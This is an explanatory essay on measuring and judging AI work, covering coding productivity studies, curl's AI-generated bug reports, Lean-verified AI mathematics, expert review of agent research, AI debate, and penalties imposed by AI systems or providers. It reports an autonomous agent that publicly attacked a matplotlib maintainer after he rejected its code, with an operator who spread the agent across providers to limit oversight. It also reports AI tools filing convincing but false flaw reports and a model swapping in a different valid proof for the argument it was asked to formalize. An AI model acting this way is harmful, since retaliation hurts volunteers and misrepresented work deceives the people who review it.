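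METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

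Some of this selection was already present in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its figures, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size. The tools it tested are also already about a year old. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a 20% speed-up using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. The trial also shows why a tool's contribution becomes harder to measure as people come to depend on it. Measuring it requires some people to work without the tool for comparison, and fewer are willing to.

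### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month before the order to 44.3 at the end of the study period.

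AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Most of that gain came as developers gained experience with the tools, not when they first adopted them. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

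The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. He and his colleagues also regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new projects and no limit on its AI budget. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. This may help explain why METR's first trial, which used large, mature projects, found no benefit.

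Reviewers could not keep up with the pull requests. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change, because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that received a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that received no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

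The company's code showed no obvious drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes, and they did not make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these signs can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth.

Public projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than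 30%.

### From written code to software in use

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits, the individual changes developers save to a project, by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. Releases, the finished versions offered to users, rose much less. A September 2026 MIT Sloan article on the study puts that increase at 30% and reports that downloads did not rise to match. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

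Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose that both kinds of work matter equally, and that A and H, the amounts of AI and human work, both start at 1:

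output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any weights, fixed human work limits how much AI can add.

### How the measure decides the verdict

A manager deciding whether to keep a coding tool could draw on any of these measures.

| Developers studied | Measure | Result with AI | Manager's likely decision |
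|---|---|---|---|
| 16 open-source developers | Their own estimate of time saved | 20% less time | Renew the tool |
| 16 open-source developers | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 19% more time | Cancel it |
| One software company | Pull requests per developer | 2.09 times as many | Buy more |
| One software company | Share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment | Down from 39% to 21% | Limit its use or add reviewers |
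| 100,000 GitHub developers | Commits | Up 180% | Buy more |
| 100,000 GitHub developers | Releases | Up 30% | Keep it if the price is low |
| App marketplaces | Total use of apps | No increase | Cut it |

Differences between tools cannot explain the first reversal, because it involves the same people doing the same tasks. The software company's chief technology officer could also truthfully report meeting the company's target, because a count of pull requests does not record who checked them. He and colleagues therefore recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

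Total use is a closer measure of contribution than a count of commits, but it depends on much besides the code. A good new app may fail to find customers, or may replace an older one without increasing total use. If human work is the bottleneck, a manager who cancels the AI tool because total use has not grown is also applying the wrong remedy, and hiring reviewers might do more good.

The choice matters beyond one company because AI developers improve what their customers pay for. If buyers reward pull requests, they favour models that produce many changes colleagues will approve. That standard becomes easier to meet once reviewers approve changes without comment.

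### The flood of reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, had to judge AI work from strangers. They estimate that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began offering rewards to outsiders who reported security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He writes that more than 15% of reports used to prove valid, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025.

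Many of the bad reports were "AI slop", in which a model had convincingly described a flaw that did not exist. The maintainers could recognize these only after investigating them. In one week of December 2025, they received twelve reports through HackerOne, the platform that handled them, and none was valid. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 20 December that he felt as if he had done nothing but deal with these reports. One of the following week's nine reports was valid, and in his next email he mentioned a 736-line report.

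Stenberg first tried milder measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers. Banned reporters could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He decided against charging a fee because it would create work and put off some people with real findings. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

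Stenberg suspected that the rewards were a large part of the problem, though the previous August he had told curl's mailing list that he doubted removing them would change much. HackerOne's figures partly supported that doubt, because they showed no meaningful rise in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid rewards. Rewards alone therefore could not explain the rise at curl.

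Ending the rewards was a badly aimed sanction on AI. The people who submitted reports lost possible income, including those who had found real flaws, while the companies whose models had written the false reports lost nothing.

### When rejecting everything is rational

Checking a report is worthwhile if its expected value exceeds the cost of the check. If p is the chance that a report is valid, V the value of a valid one and c the cost of checking, maintainers gain by reading it only when

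pV > c, or p > c ÷ V

Suppose that checking any report takes maintainers two hours, that a valid report saves them 20 hours of searching for the flaw themselves, and that an invalid one saves them nothing. Reading reports then saves time overall only if more than 10% are valid. The share of valid reports at curl was above 10% before 2025, fell below it during 2025 and was above it again by April 2026.

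| For every 100 reports | 15% valid | 5% valid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid reports | 15 | 5 |
| Hours saved by valid reports | 300 | 100 |
| Hours spent checking | 200 | 200 |
| Net gain in hours | 100 | −100 |

When 5% of reports are valid, maintainers who reject everything are 100 hours better off, but they lose five real findings. They would do better still by reading only those five, but they cannot identify them without reading the rest. AI can make the problem worse by making reports longer as well as by adding false ones. If each check took four hours, reading the reports would be worthwhile only if more than 20% were valid, and even curl's earlier reports would not have met that threshold.

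A quick first test can keep some of the valid reports from being lost. Suppose the maintainers require each report to include a small program that demonstrates the flaw, and running it takes 12 minutes. If four of the five valid reports and 19 of the 95 invalid ones pass, the maintainers spend 20 hours on the test and 46 hours checking the 23 that remain. They gain 80 hours from the four valid reports, a net gain of 14 hours, and lose one real finding instead of five.

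curl already had such a test for pull requests. About 200 automated jobs examine each one before a maintainer needs to look at it, and Stenberg believes this is why AI-written pull requests had not become a problem. Software can likewise check a mathematical proof if someone has written it in a suitable formal language. A security report is harder to automate, because someone must decide whether the behaviour it describes could harm anyone in practice.

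The calculation also leaves out curl's users. If a flaw would waste 1,000 hours of their time in total, checking a report for two hours would be worthwhile for society even if only one in 500 were valid. But volunteers do the checking, and users mostly don't pay them. Rejecting code can also be risky for maintainers. An AI agent attacked one maintainer's reputation after he turned down its code.

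### Better reports, and still too many

After the rewards ended, the number of reports fell. curl had moved its reporting to GitHub, but the maintainers could not publish or label invalid reports there as they wanted. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of valid reports at 15% to 16%, although nearly every reporter now used AI and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

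Ending the rewards may have driven away careless reporters, but better AI tools are more likely to be the main cause. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. Ending curl's rewards could not have improved the reports to all of those projects.

The difficulty with the better reports was their volume. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At two hours each, checking 30 reports a month would take 60 hours, compared with about 13 at the 2024 rate, and the valid ones also need fixes. The team could therefore run out of time even if every report were worth checking.

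The maintainers therefore refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg told everyone else that even an emergency would have to wait until August. He describes the break in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and returned to code they had neglected. The backlog they feared did not arrive. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 8 August, they received seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of them valid and of low severity.

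He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. No new customers bought support contracts to get around the pause, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried, though they may not have known about the pause.

Refusing every report that involved AI would have done curl much more harm. On 13 December 2025, when false reports were near their worst, Stenberg wrote in an email that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools. He writes that by late 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanner to find one that could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The project fixed it in October. The maintainers considered it serious enough to bring their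 next release forward by several weeks, but the report would have had to wait if it had come in July.

Stenberg now rejects the advice to "ignore the slop", because a flaw endangers users whether a person or an AI finds it. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, though attackers also learn of them slightly earlier. Reports of more serious flaws stay private. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own voice and not to paste in long AI-generated text.

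In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three were not bugs and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it reported. So 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities and 91% were real problems of some kind. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought too many bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities, and said curl might leave the programme if the findings remained so trivial. Because all 45 came from one known source, the maintainers could judge it by its record and drop it without refusing anyone else's reports, which they had never managed with reporters who could return under a new name.

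## Judging proofs and research that few people can check

Automated tests can show that a program fails, but a program that passes them may still be wrong. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof, even one too long for any person to read. This became very important in 2026, when AI systems produced mathematics faster than mathematicians could study it.

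On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and predict infinite speeds. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that another model then took 17 hours to write the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts and claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems.

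### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, an author writes the claim as a formal statement and then supplies a proof. Lean breaks the proof into basic steps, and a small core program checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from an axiom, a definition or a result it has already checked.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "x is even" means that x = 2k for some whole number k. A proof could run as follows:

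1. Suppose that a and b are even, so a = 2m and b = 2n.
2. The proof must now supply a whole number k for which a + b = 2k.
3. The author proposes k = m + n.
4. Lean substitutes this value and confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), using a rule of arithmetic it has already checked.

If the author had proposed k = m × n, Lean would have rejected the proof at the last step. Whether Lean accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it or how convincing it sounds, so a model cannot use flattery to get a proof accepted.

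Authors can still cheat by using Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, or by adding axioms of their own. Reviewers have to rule out both, which is easy because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. The core program could also contain a bug, which is a reason to use more than one checker.

The largest test of this method so far came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checkers had accepted every step. This check was possible long before anyone understood the argument.

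### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the formal statement it receives, but not whether that statement matches what the author meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example, which is simplified here. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting 0 as a natural number. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0.

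A translator can still write the definition in Lean, using a standard function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore treats N as 0 and will accept a proof that N is less than 10, with every step valid, even though the number in the textbook's sentence doesn't exist.

A translator could also make a simple mistake, such as writing "prime" where the original says "odd". If the original claim was that there are infinitely many odd numbers, Lean would still accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because both claims are true.

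Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. For a famous conjecture, this is far less work than reading the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and people had written it into Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before the 2026 proof existed. Translating a whole textbook is much harder. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one of the books, Meta reported in its paper that it had formalized 56% of the target statements. A Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful, and those systems evidently missed errors that a knowledgeable person could see.

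Bastounis and his colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than any computational problem. Because the result covers all possible texts, including contrived ones, it gives little reason to distrust a short statement that several experts have read. But it does give reason to doubt any promise of fully automatic translation.

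### What the Navier–Stokes proof settled

A Lean check leaves several questions for people to answer.

| Question about the result | Who can answer it | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the formal assumptions? | Lean | Yes |
| Does the formal statement match the prize problem? | Experts who read the statement | Apparently yes |
| Does the written paper contain the proof that Lean checked? | Experts who compare the two | Not throughout |
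| Is it the problem that mathematicians cared about? | Mathematicians in the field | For most of them, no |
| Does the proof help people understand fluids? | Mathematicians who study it | Very little |

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, but the two differ. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean proof needs five and so proves a weaker result. In another, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof therefore cannot confirm the paper's argument, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

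A plausible cause, they suggest, is that an AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will succeed with any valid proof, whether or not it follows the original. To illustrate this, they asked ChatGPT to write in Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT instead found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

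The mismatch probably does not threaten the main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Mathematicians had a more serious complaint about which problem OpenAI had solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, allows an external force to act on the fluid, so OpenAI's proof met its written terms. But the proof depends on a very contrived force, and Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether the equations break down without any external force. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never answer that question.

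In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several mathematicians said they believed the AI's proof was correct but had trouble getting any insight from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans" but that it could help the field after serious rewriting. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticizing AI companies' "misaligned goals". OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group, which would have no say in how fast the company pursued new results.

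OpenAI lost some goodwill because of the criticism, but mathematicians had few other ways to penalize the company. It had already said it would not claim the prize, and mathematicians do not decide which of its models get computing power.

### What people have checked in the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

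About 156 of the 372 main results (42%) came with a Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI promised more Lean proofs, so the share may have risen since.

People quickly found errors in the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but that is a minimum because it counts only the errors found early. Repairs are also normal in new mathematics, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain mistakes.

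The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The advisory group had not endorsed the findings, and probably no one has read most of them carefully yet.

One exception is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, at 1/2. OpenAI's manuscripts claim only that none lies beyond a fixed boundary, at 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not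 the Riemann*, by the blogger kwnorton, cites a Georgia Tech account from three days later. In that account, Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work, said he believed the 11/12 version was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

Alpöge has since proved the conclusion in a different way, by showing that every zero lies at 1/2 and so none lies beyond 7/8. OpenAI's manuscript could still contain errors even though its conclusion is true, so mathematicians who want to reuse its methods still have to check it.

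A Lean proof also does not show that a result is new. In August, OpenAI released ten results, each with a Lean proof, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Sometimes outsiders have had nothing to check. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. On the same day, it published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. Two of the researchers who proposed that hypothesis joined the group examining the result. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence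 prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group stressed that taking part did not certify the proof, and one member said they were working unpaid. A day earlier, the advisory group had warned against such arrangements because a company that picks its own reviewers can benefit from their reputation.

### AI research that its judges already understood

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. An experiment can run without errors and still be badly chosen, and a conclusion can go well beyond the data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used judges who already knew the subject unusually well. They gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had an author of each paper review what the agents wrote.

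One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate money for experiments. It could read the web but could not find the answer there.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The agent had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to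 follow.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests, settled on less interesting claims and did not start again when the work went badly. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

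Each agent could send paper drafts to an AI reviewer that saw nothing else. In about 15 rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They saw similar failures when they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both models are now several releases old. The rejections are therefore better evidence about how to judge such work than about what current AI can do.

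The method takes a lot of expert time, because each reviewer had spent months on the question before spending days on the review. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much less reliable. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The method also needs a person who has already worked on the question, so it cannot be used to assess research that only AI has attempted.

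### When AI helps the judge

One proposal for judging work that few people can check is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The person may not be able to find an error alone, but the opposing system can win by pointing it out.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters who had the text defended different answers and could quote passages, which software checked against the original. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. More persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate. These results are encouraging, but judges usually have weaker evidence than quotations verified against a short story.

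In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They asked people who held either mainstream or sceptical views to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The researchers already knew the answers. Some judges followed a debate between two AI advisers, while others heard from a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, but only to about 70%. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and only about five for sceptics.

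*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and University of Oxford, June 2026) makes the single-adviser case look worse. The paper reports that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study measured persuasion, so it does not show that the AI led people to false beliefs. But if a system can raise more money than a professional can, people's willingness to support it is poor evidence that it deserves support.

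These results are compatible because, in a debate, each side's persuasive skill counters the other's. This protects the judge less if one debater is much more skilful, or if both come from the same model family and share a mistake that neither will challenge.

### Work that could still support a sanction

Formal proof gives judges who are weaker than the AI the firmest basis for a sanction, provided that people choose the statement to be proved. They can write down the theorem they want before the AI starts, have experts read it, and refuse credit until several proof checkers accept a proof. They don't need to understand the proof or trust the model. This lets them penalize false claims. It doesn't prevent results that are correct but useless, so people also have to choose problems worth solving.

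Long proofs without a formal version could support a sanction on their source, even though nobody can check them all. Suppose that a share e of the results contains a serious error and that a reviewer notices such an error with probability d. The chance of catching at least one in a random sample of n results is about

1 − (1 − e × d)ⁿ

If 10% of results are wrong and reviewers catch every error they meet, a sample of 20 results has an 88% chance of exposing at least one error. If they catch only half, the chance falls to 64%, and they would need a sample of 45 to reach 90%. Reviewers could feasibly check a sample of that size from the roughly 216 results that OpenAI released without Lean proofs. Journals and funders could then stop considering unformalized results from a developer with a poor record. Somebody other than the developer would have to draw the sample and pay the reviewers.

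People can apply a similar sanction to open-ended research while they still have unpublished answers of their own to compare it with. A developer could use a set of questions with such answers to decide whether a model should do research at all, but not whether a particular new finding is right. Debate provides weaker evidence. At 70% accuracy, it could help people choose which claims to examine more closely, but its outcome would be a poor reason to retire a model. When the only evidence is the AI's own argument for its work, a judge who knows less than the AI has almost no basis for a sanction.

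## When an AI or its provider penalizes people

AI systems and their providers can also penalize people. Since 2025, Anthropic has let its models close conversations with abusive users, an AI agent has attacked a volunteer who rejected its code, and OpenAI has moved to cut off a large customer. The remedy depends on who decided to impose the penalty. A developer can retrain a model that penalizes people wrongly, but people penalized by a company, or by a stranger running an agent at home, need a contract, a court or another supplier.

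### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). Claude can leave as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect a persistently harmful or abusive user, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic directs Claude not to leave when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

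The user loses very little. They can't send new messages in that conversation, but their other conversations stay open and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which Anthropic allowed so that nobody would lose a long conversation they cared about. Unlike bacteria in a nodule that the plant has cut off, the user can return to the same provider.

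Claude decides when to end a conversation, but Anthropic set the conditions and can withdraw the ability. Anthropic built the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, though it says it remains highly uncertain about their moral status. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. This behaviour doesn't establish that the model felt anything. If the purpose is to let Claude leave, the user's loss is a side effect that Anthropic had good reason to keep small.

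Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice Claude's ability to end conversations, even when they discussed highly controversial subjects. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into leaving, but it kept chatting. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often Claude leaves, but it is consistent with a feature meant for extreme cases. If Claude left by mistake, an innocent user would lose only a few seconds. Leaving the decision to a model would be much harder to defend if the penalty were a suspended account.

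### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to send a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. As Willison (2026) recounts, Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through online accounts without waiting for a person's instructions.

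The attack ran to about 1,100 words. According to PC Gamer, Shambaugh complained that it used the language of oppression and that the agent had used his personal information against him. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new code contribution, to spare its volunteers work. It had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than he would have spent fixing it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running it, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. The agent therefore penalized Shambaugh for a decision that turned out to be right, although he had not based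 it on the merits of the code.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he says he did not ask for the post or read it before publication. He had told the agent to find projects, write code and open pull requests by itself, and his day-to-day messages were mostly as short as "Respond how you want". He says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally.

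He had also given the agent a personality file that described it as a programming god and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." The file contained no elaborate trick for getting around a model's safeguards. One line invited the agent to rewrite the file as it learned who it was, and the operator could not say when some of the most combative lines had appeared. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, he guessed that "Don't stand down" was added after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

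The evidence that the agent acted alone is fairly good but incomplete. Shambaugh obtained a record of its GitHub activity, which showed that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could not have typed everything, though one short message could still have prompted the post. The operator was anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down his part, but Shambaugh came to believe him. By the operator's account, the agent decided to attack after he had chosen to let it publish without review. He also left it running for six days after the attack.

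Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but its reporter used AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The site took the article down and admitted the fabrication. Shambaugh was better prepared than most people would have been. He thinks he limited the damage because he already understood such agents and had removed much of his personal information from the internet.

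The attack did not get the code accepted, but attacks like it could make maintainers less willing to reject bad work. If one rejection in 100 provokes an attack that takes eight hours to answer, the average rejection takes almost five minutes longer. For a maintainer who can dismiss a bad change in two minutes, that more than triples the average time needed to reject one. Nobody knows the real rate, and one case isn't enough to estimate it. This calculation also leaves out fear, which could affect volunteers who have never been attacked.

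People had little means of penalizing the agent in return. It wrongly claimed on GitHub that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Its operator can switch it off, and the account has since gone quiet, but outsiders didn't know who he was. He had also rotated among models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did, which made it harder for any of them to notice what it was doing and cut him off. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people identify AI agents, trace them to their operators and hold those operators liable.

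### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

OpenAI's managers, not its models, decided to penalize Cursor, the AI code editor used in METR's first trial. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) calls this the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

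OpenAI based the penalty on a prediction, much as the Pentagon had dropped Claude over what Anthropic might do later. Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia relate OpenAI's claim that the social network X broke a contract with it after Musk bought X. But X's conduct is only indirect evidence about Cursor, which had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost that option and might have had to prove a breach.

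Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic. Truell had a reason to reassure customers, and even 5% of traffic can include programmers who rely heavily on one model. Those programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Cursor would lose the convenience of offering the models directly.

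It would also lose its contractual right to future OpenAI models such as Astra, as IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out. That loss could grow with each new release. IDC, a market research firm, says model access has become a means of competing, since the decision helps Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI may sincerely distrust Musk and also welcome the advantage, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

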